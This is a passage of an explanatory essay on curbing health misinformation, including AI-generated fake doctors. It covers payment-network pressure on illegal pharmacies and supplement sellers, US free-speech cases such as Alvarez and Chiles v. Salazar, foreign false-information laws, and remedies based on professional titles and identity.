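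In September 2010 the large American registrar eNom agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies, to identify illegal ones. Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 .com addresses that spammers were using to advertise pharmacies that autumn. eNom had registered 1,223 of them and froze 825, which was about two-thirds of its share but less than 6% of the full list. It froze most of them on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the researchers finished collecting the spam. An earlier study of Storm had found that spammers used an address for less than six days on average.

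Certification is meant to separate legal pharmacies from illegal ones before they can advertise, but a licence displayed on a website is easy to forge. According to CircleID, pharmacy regulators in two US states and three Canadian provinces told registrars in writing that EvaPharmacy, a huge illegal network run from Russia, was using forged licences. A certificate is useful only if the advertising company checks it with the issuer.

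The accreditation that Google required from 2010, during the investigation that cost it $500 million, was much harder to fake because it involved an inspection. But it applied only to paid advertisements. Illegal pharmacies could still hack ordinary websites to redirect people from search results to a pharmacy. Virus Bulletin's *Investigating the abuse of search engines to promote illicit online pharmacies* (2011) estimates that this produced 3 to 32 purchases per 1,000 searches for drugs, and concludes that search probably accounted for more illegal sales than email did.

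A platform could certify the doctors in advertisements by asking advertisers for each doctor's licence number and checking it against the official register. This would catch an invented doctor such as Kilo's Elizabeth Hartman, but a deepfake of a real doctor with a genuine licence would pass unless the platform also contacted the doctor. The check also wouldn't apply to ordinary posts, such as those that spread the Taylor-Robinson videos.

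### Would it work against supplement sellers?

Today's supplement sellers depend on card payments at least as much as the spammers did. They also need accounts with companies such as Meta, Amazon and TikTok, which are fewer and better known than the registrars and hosting companies that spammers used. In principle this makes the sellers easier to disrupt.

A test purchase costs little and could show whether several websites belong to the same seller. Suppose an investigator bought something from each of the three websites that used the name of the Taiwanese eye specialist Da-Wen Lu. If all three payments went to the same merchant account, that would be good evidence of a single seller. When the sale goes through a marketplace such as Amazon, the card payment may identify only the marketplace, so the investigator would need the marketplace to name the seller.

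Closing an account could also hurt more than an unlikely fine. If a bank holds back 10% of revenue for six months, a seller with sales of $100,000 a month could lose about $60,000. Health fraud is worthwhile because punishment is unlikely, and a regulator could make punishment more likely by threatening that money without spending years in court. Sellers whose banks consider them low-risk would have less to lose.

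The main difficulty is that selling a supplement is usually legal. A pharmacy breaks the law each time it sells prescription drugs without a prescription, and a counterfeiter infringes a trademark. The berry seller's bottles do contain berry extract, but his video is unlawful, and his bank never sees it. Levchenko and colleagues noted that drugs, counterfeits and pirated software gave banks a legal basis for refusing payments, but called herbal products "a more complex issue" because they were largely unregulated.

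Nobody can make the software company's kind of complaint either, because no company owns the idea of a diabetes cure, and a doctor whose face a seller has copied can't complain of a counterfeit product. Card networks could accept complaints from regulators instead, starting with plain claims to cure serious diseases, which in the US generally make the product an unapproved drug. The system should exclude vaguer claims such as "supports healthy blood sugar", because banks aren't equipped to judge the evidence and might drop honest supplement companies to be safe.

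The affiliate system creates another problem, because a shop may not control who promotes it. If a card network closed a shop's account because of one video, a competitor could make a video of a fake doctor praising that shop and then report it. The network would need evidence that the shop had paid the person behind the video, or had kept paying them after a warning.

### When payment pressure fails

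Closing accounts works only if opening new ones is slow. In November 2011, brand owners complained about both merchant accounts used by PharmCash, a pharmacy business. Within two months, PharmCash had replaced them with two more at the same banks. After more complaints, it moved to two banks in China. In 2011, even companies that specialised in high-risk sellers took at least five days to provide an account. If a payment company now approves a new shop within an hour, a complaint that takes weeks will achieve little unless the company also checks whether the same person has just lost another account.

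Cryptocurrency lets sellers avoid banks, but only if customers are willing to use it. McCoy and colleagues report that some counterfeit software sellers tried Bitcoin after losing their card accounts, and that it did not work well. Silk Road, an anonymous online market, did use Bitcoin successfully, and *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) counted more than 24,400 items for sale there. Silk Road's customers had gone looking for an illegal market, whereas someone who sees a menopause remedy on Facebook can decide that paying in Bitcoin is not worth the trouble. Cryptocurrency is more familiar now than in 2012, so it may work better for sellers than these results suggest.

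Some people who make health content never ask their audience for money. If a channel with a synthetic doctor earns advertising revenue, the platform can still cut off that revenue, as Google did for ten of the South Korean videos it reviewed. But a person who makes anti-vaccine videos out of conviction may earn nothing from them, so there would be no payment to block.

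## What can the law do about false health claims that sell nothing?

Suppose an activist makes a video in which an AI-generated paediatrician describes forty children who died in her hospital after measles vaccination. The paediatrician, the hospital and the deaths are invented, and the activist knows it. She posts the video because she wants parents to refuse the vaccine, and it includes no link, product or advertising.

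Because the activist isn't advertising anything, the FTC can't ask her for evidence as it can the berry seller. A real hospital could sue over a false story that named it, but she made up the hospital in her story. Congress could not close this gap just by extending the FTC's powers, because the Constitution protects her speech much more strongly than the berry seller's advertising.

### Why advertising gets less protection

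In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertisements in which electric utilities encouraged people to use more power. The case, *Central Hudson*, gave courts four questions to ask about any restriction on commercial speech:

1. Is the speech about something lawful, and is it free of deception? If not, the Constitution does not protect it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
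3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no broader than it needs to be?

New York's ban failed on the last question, as did the FDA's refusal to consider disclaimers for the supplement sellers Pearson and Shaw. The berry seller's advertisement fails on the first question because it is misleading.

The Court has given two main reasons for treating advertisers differently. Advertisers know their own products, so they can check what they say, and they want to make sales, so a rule against deception is unlikely to deter them from speaking. A person who comments on vaccine policy may have neither that knowledge nor a sales motive, and might say nothing rather than risk a fine for an honest mistake.

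A law that restricts other speech because of its content usually has to pass a much harder test called strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Preventing deaths from measles is surely a compelling interest, but it is hard to write a law that covers the activist's video without also threatening a parent who is wrong about a side effect.

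### A lie about a medal

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. Federal law made it a crime to falsely claim a military honour, but the Supreme Court struck the law down 6–3 in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

The government argued that false statements deserve no protection. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, replied that the law had traditionally punished falsehood only when it came with something else, as in fraud, perjury or defamation. Two other justices applied a less demanding test and thought a narrower law, perhaps one requiring specific harm, might survive. Even the three dissenters, who would have upheld the conviction, warned against punishing false statements about history, social science and other matters of public concern.

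In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a case about a counsellor, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that governments can punish fraud and defamation but can't combine those old exceptions into a general power over false statements.

Congress responded to *Alvarez* in 2013 with a fraud law that bans lying about a medal to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. The activist gains nothing tangible, so a health law on the same model would not apply to her. The two justices who applied the less demanding test left some room for a law against knowingly inventing medical events in a way likely to cause physical harm, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on such a law.

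### Selling a book about a cure

Advertising is hardest to distinguish from other speech when the product is itself a set of claims. NewMarket Health, a publisher, sold a guide to reversing diabetes in 28 days, first for $150 and later for $250. In its advertisements, Dr Richard Gerhauser said that after 37 years in practice he had discovered an at-home treatment that involved no drugs, diet or exercise. The FTC sued NewMarket and a related company, Agora Financial, in October 2019.

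The judge refused to apply the usual rule that health claims need competent and reliable scientific evidence. He reasoned that a pill has to work, whereas a book serves its purpose once someone reads it, and the reader can ignore the advice (Tushnet, 2020). The FTC conceded that the book was not commercial speech. The judge therefore asked only whether the advertisements described the book's contents accurately.

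Under that test, the FTC could stop two claims. The advertisements promised that customers need not change their diets, but the book recommended low-carbohydrate food and intermittent fasting. The advertisements also said the method was scientifically proven to work in 28 days, although nobody had tested it and one study cited in the book ran for 24 weeks. The FTC could not stop the company from advertising the theory that radiation from electronic devices causes diabetes, because the book contained that theory.

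Tushnet objects to the judge's remark that neither he nor the FTC was well equipped to assess a clinical trial. Courts already assess trials in cases about drug sales, and the science is no harder when the company is selling a book. She points out that the ruling rewards a marketer for putting the false claims into the book first. But she admits she can't see a safer rule. If publishers had to prove everything in the books they advertised, they could hardly sell a book of unorthodox medical opinion, even one that later turned out to be right.

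Generative AI makes this loophole cheaper to use. At the token price assumed earlier for health articles, a model could write a 50,000-word book for about 65 cents. A seller could write the advertisement first and generate a book to match it. Inventing an author would still cause him problems, because advertising a doctor's 37 years of experience misdescribes a book that no doctor wrote.

In a 2021 settlement with the FTC, the companies agreed to pay more than $2 million and to stop making such diabetes claims without competent and reliable scientific evidence, a standard the judge had declined to impose. The FTC sent out 34,893 refunds, including some for financial publications.

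Four months after the order, the consumer group Truth in Advertising complained to the FTC that the companies were still marketing unproven treatments. The group's *Violations of Stipulated Order in FTC v. Agora Financial, LLC, et al* (2021) lists more than 300 videos, web posts and other items as violations.

### Does earning money from views count as selling?

A newspaper's articles are not commercial speech even though the paper earns money from advertising, so income alone can't make speech commercial. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court treated a condom manufacturer's mailed pamphlets about sexually transmitted disease as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to a product, and served the company's economic interests. None of these facts would necessarily have been enough on its own.

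The table applies that reasoning to accounts like those that fact-checkers have found.

| What the account does | Is it selling? | Probable treatment in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a supplement and links to a shop | Yes | Commercial speech |
| Warns about vaccines, then sends followers to a shop | Yes, in two steps | Commercial, if a regulator can connect the steps |
| Builds an audience in order to sell something later | Not yet | Uncertain |
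| Takes a share of YouTube's advertising revenue | Only viewers' attention | Probably not commercial |
| Earns nothing | No | Not commercial |

The third row covers many of the TikTok accounts with synthetic doctors. The FTC could argue that the early videos are the first stage of a sales campaign, as a free seminar can be. It would need evidence of a plan, such as messages between the owners or earlier accounts that followed the same pattern. By the time a product appears, millions of people may have seen the false claims, and the owner can delete the old videos or sell the account.

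A rule that also treated revenue from views as commercial seems too broad. It would apply to podcasters, newspapers and doctors who make educational videos, and a journalist who reported an early study of a new drug might need clinical trials to support the article. The argument for the rule is that someone who makes up a cancer cure to earn money from YouTube has the same motive as someone who makes one up to sell pills, and may hurt viewers just as badly. But YouTube can already stop paying an account under its own rules.

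### Laws that go further

Many governments have passed laws against false information that apply whether or not it sells anything. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) examined 409 laws, bills, codes and policies from 1995 to 2025. The number covering public health rose from 12 in 2019 to 36 in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and reached 89 by 2025.

Most of the 409 rely on punishment. Fines appear in 70% and imprisonment in 59%, but only 26% let an authority require a correction. A quarter let an official body decide what is true. By 2025, 69 covered people who share a falsehood unintentionally or carelessly, which could include someone who forwards a fake doctor's warning to family.

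Countries with less political freedom tend to grant stronger powers, but the correlation is weak (−0.35). Freedom scores account for only about 12% of the variation between countries, so authoritarian government alone doesn't explain these laws. The survey counts powers that exist on paper, and some of the pandemic laws are still valid but rarely enforced. It doesn't measure whether any of these powers reduced the number of people who believed a false claim.

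Courts have overturned some laws that let officials decide what is true. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down rules for a government unit that would have identified false information about the Indian government, and in November 2025 Mongolia's Constitutional Court struck down a criminal ban on false information. No court had struck down any of the surveyed laws on how platforms run their services, but two rulings are too few to establish a pattern.

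Legislators have increasingly regulated platforms. The share of new measures that did so rose from 38% before 2016 to 69% from 2023 to 2025, while the share aimed at people who create false content fell from 89% to 65%.

Britain's **false communications offence**, in the Online Safety Act 2023, makes it a crime to send a message that the sender knows to be false, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience, without a reasonable excuse. The offence doesn't require a sale, and it would cover someone who tells people to drink bleach in the hope that they will be hurt.

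The offence fits the activist less well. She knows her story is false, but she may believe that children are safer without the vaccine, so prosecutors would struggle to show that she meant to harm them. They might argue that she meant to terrify parents, which could count as psychological harm. The berry seller would probably escape conviction too, because he wants his customers' money and doesn't care whether they get hurt. Parliament had good reason to require both knowledge and intent, because this protects people who are honestly wrong, but it also means the offence misses most health disinformation.

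A 2024 Australian bill would have required platforms to manage the risks of misinformation. The media regulator could have enforced standards if the platforms' own codes were inadequate. The bill covered content that was reasonably verifiable as false and reasonably likely to contribute to serious harm, including harm to public health. The government abandoned it that November after sustained political opposition. Critics feared that platforms would remove lawful opinions to avoid penalties.

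The requirement of serious harm was meant to exempt trivial falsehoods. But Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues needed a detailed model and a lot of judgement to separate the harmful from the trivial in a sample of only 112 items. A platform would have to predict which of millions of posts would cause serious harm, many of them before anyone had reacted.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services every year. These risks include serious negative effects on public health, and the platforms must consider how fake accounts and automated manipulation contribute to them. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and submit to independent audits. Platforms that fail to comply can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

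The Act does not make the activist's video illegal or require a platform to remove every false statement about vaccines. A platform might stop recommending videos from new accounts that feature dozens of synthetic doctors, or stop paying those accounts. The European Commission can then assess whether those steps are adequate without ruling on each video. Someone still has to decide what counts as a dangerous medical falsehood, and the Act moves that decision to the platform, a private company. Abbas and colleagues note that supervising large platforms takes a lot of technical skill and staff.

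A similar duty would be difficult to impose in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to two state laws back to the lower courts, but indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. American platforms can voluntarily refuse the activist's video, but a law requiring them to make certain lawful opinions less visible would face a serious constitutional challenge.

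### What doctors tell their patients

Regulators may have more control over real doctors, who need a licence to practise. California tried to use that control with AB 2098, a 2022 law that let medical boards discipline doctors for giving patients COVID-19 misinformation. It defined misinformation as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care". The law covered only advice or treatment given to a doctor's own patients, so it would not have applied to a social media video.

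In *Hoeg v. Newsom* (2023), Judge William Shubb of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked enforcement of the law against the doctors and groups who had sued, because he found the definition too vague. According to the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented five of the doctors, he found them "unable to determine if their intended conduct contradicts the scientific consensus". Another federal judge in California had refused to block the same law a month earlier.

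Opponents of AB 2098 included civil liberties groups as well as people who doubted vaccines. Two California branches of the American Civil Liberties Union supported the challenge to the law, as the ACLU of Northern California's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California* (2023) shows. The legislature repealed the law later that year.

The dispute continued because medical boards could still discipline doctors under their general powers. In April 2024, Judge Shubb denied a preliminary injunction that would have stopped them. The doctors' lawyer, Jaffe (2024), writes in *Judge Shubb Denies the Preliminary Injunction in Kory v. Bonta* that Shubb regarded whatever a doctor tells a patient about medical care as incidental to treatment, and therefore open to regulation.

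*Chiles v. Salazar* undermined that reasoning. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of anyone under 18, while allowing them to offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only conversation, said the ban violated her freedom of speech. On 31 March 2026, eight of the nine justices agreed that lower courts had not examined the ban strictly enough. They reasoned that calling speech a treatment does not make it conduct, and that Colorado allowed one viewpoint while forbidding the other.

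In the only dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that Chiles was treating patients under a state licence. She wrote that states have always regulated medical care, much of which consists of talking. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* similarly warns that professions will lose much of their power to set rules for what their members say. Bloomberg Law's *Doctors Can’t Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door* takes the opposite view, accepting that some doctors will say dangerous things but considering official control of medical truth more dangerous.

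The ruling soon affected cases about COVID-19. According to Jaffe (2026), in *Cert Denied in Stockton v. Brown, BUT WE’RE NOT DONE*, Washington State told the Supreme Court in April 2026 that its medical commission had withdrawn charges against doctors. In August, Shubb reversed his position in the California case. Grimes (2026), a strong critic of the state's pandemic policies, reports that Shubb issued a preliminary order barring the medical boards from investigating or punishing three doctors for the viewpoint of their advice to patients about COVID-19.

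*Chiles* protects sellers less than these cases might suggest. The Constitution still does not protect fraud. Patients can still sue for malpractice, because they have to prove that bad care injured them. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a health law that restricts content without favouring a viewpoint would be a harder case.

The decision also offers some support for laws against synthetic doctors. The majority observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications rather than opinions. A rule against falsely claiming to hold a medical licence is about qualifications, and applies equally to a fake doctor who praises vaccines and one who attacks them. *Chiles* mainly weakens the power to discipline a real doctor who sincerely gives bad advice.

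### Who decides what is false?

Supporters of laws like AB 2098 point first to COVID-19 deaths. California's legislature cited nearly 90,000 in the state, and federal data showing that unvaccinated people were 11 times as likely to die of the disease as vaccinated people. If false claims led even a small share of the unvaccinated to refuse the vaccine, many people would have died while waiting for debate to correct those claims. Courts already rely on medical consensus to judge health claims about products for sale, as they did in the case against the Kaadt brothers.

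Opponents reply that medical consensus has sometimes been badly wrong. The majority in *Chiles* pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Under Colorado's reasoning, a state could at that time have punished counsellors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

An investigation can discourage doctors from speaking even if it ends without a penalty. Brian Tyson, one of the three doctors in the California case, told Grimes that someone reported him to the medical board after he gave television interviews recommending the antiparasitic drug ivermectin instead of vaccination. He kept his licence. Large randomised trials found that ivermectin did not help people with COVID-19, so the board had reason for concern. But another doctor who saw what happened to Tyson might have kept quiet about a justified doubt.

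The problem is harder when the authority's own position is in dispute. California's legislature had relied on figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. For years the CDC stated on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025 it revised the page to call this "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. The federal health department defended the change as a more accurate account of the evidence. The American Academy of Pediatrics and many researchers rejected it, citing large studies in several countries that found no link.

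If a law defined misinformation as whatever contradicts the CDC, a paediatrician who told parents that vaccines do not cause autism would have complied with it in October 2025 but might have broken it by December. A law based on scientific consensus would not depend on one agency, but it would have the same vagueness that led Shubb to block AB 2098.

The dispute can also affect ordinary consumer protection, as the FTC's interest in gender-related care shows. In July 2025 the agency held a workshop on what it called the dangers of "gender-affirming care" for minors, which can include puberty blockers and hormones. It then asked the public whether providers had made false or unsupported claims about such treatment. Supporters saw this as the FTC's normal job, since patients pay for the care, and pointed to systematic reviews that found the evidence of benefit weak. Opponents, including groups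 representing doctors and transgender people, saw it as political interference with care that several major medical associations support.

In a separate dispute, a court ruled that the federal health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., could not use a declaration to create new standards of care that would exclude providers from federal health programmes. The California Attorney General's Office, which opposes the federal policy, described the ruling as a victory for the states that had sued. The court did not need to settle the medical question to rule on the secretary's authority.

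These disputes are a good reason not to let one official define medical truth, but a weaker reason to protect every invented fact. People can disagree in good faith about how to interpret vaccine studies, whereas a court can check whether the activist's hospital exists. Under a law limited to knowing fabrication of events, patients or documents, courts would settle questions much like those in any fraud trial. A government that wanted to silence critics could still abuse such a law, and it would not cover most misleading health content.

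### Rules that do not depend on medical truth

A regulator can avoid judging the activist's claim about the vaccine by asking who is speaking. If the activist copied a real paediatrician, that doctor might sue for misuse of her name and face. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2025 Danish proposal that would give people rights over realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice. Such a right would help David Taylor-Robinson whether or not a video of him sold a probiotic, but it would not help against a video of an invented doctor.

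Laws that protect professional titles could cover some false health claims that sell nothing. Britain's Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to falsely and wilfully pretend to be a registered doctor, even if no money changes hands. This could apply to someone who runs a Facebook account as "Dr Alejandro Gómez". It less clearly applies to someone who posts a video of a separate character pretending to be a doctor, as many of the Facebook accounts that Maldita.es found did. Legislators could cover such videos by forbidding people to present an invented person as a licensed clinician.

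In the United States, that law would have to survive a challenge under *Alvarez*, which also concerned a man who lied about his credentials. The government could argue that a false medical title is more dangerous than a false claim to a medal, because patients act on a doctor's advice. The law would be easier to defend if it exempted obvious satire and fiction and required proof that the maker meant viewers to rely on the title. It seems more likely to survive than a ban on false claims about vaccines, though a court could still strike it down.

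Limits on automated accounts also don't restrict content. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids people to use an undisclosed bot to mislead someone in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An anti-vaccine bot does neither, so the law has almost the same gap as health-fraud law. California could extend the law to bots used to influence health decisions, but it still wouldn't cover the activist if she posted her generated video by hand from one account.

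Rules about accounts are more useful against networks. A platform that finds one person secretly running 50 accounts can close them without deciding whether their claims are true. It could also require anyone with a very large audience to verify their identity privately. But anonymity also protects honest people, such as a nurse who reports unsafe conditions at her hospital, so requiring everyone to post under their real name would do considerable harm.

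Finally, governments can publish better information. In *Alvarez*, Kennedy suggested that an online database of medal winners would expose liars without punishing anyone. Medical registers already let people check whether someone is a doctor. Anyone who searches the British register for the activist's paediatrician will not find her, but someone who has just watched an upsetting one-minute video may not think to look. Platforms could search the register for viewers and show the result beside the video.

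Correcting the claim itself is harder, because the audience has to trust whoever makes the correction. Sweden has had a Psychological Defence Agency since 2022, but it deals with harmful foreign influence, not with a Swedish parent who invents a hospital. The CDC's change of position also shows the danger of relying on a single official source. A parent who doubts the activist's story would be better off if her own doctor, a medical association and a children's hospital had each explained the evidence before she saw the video.
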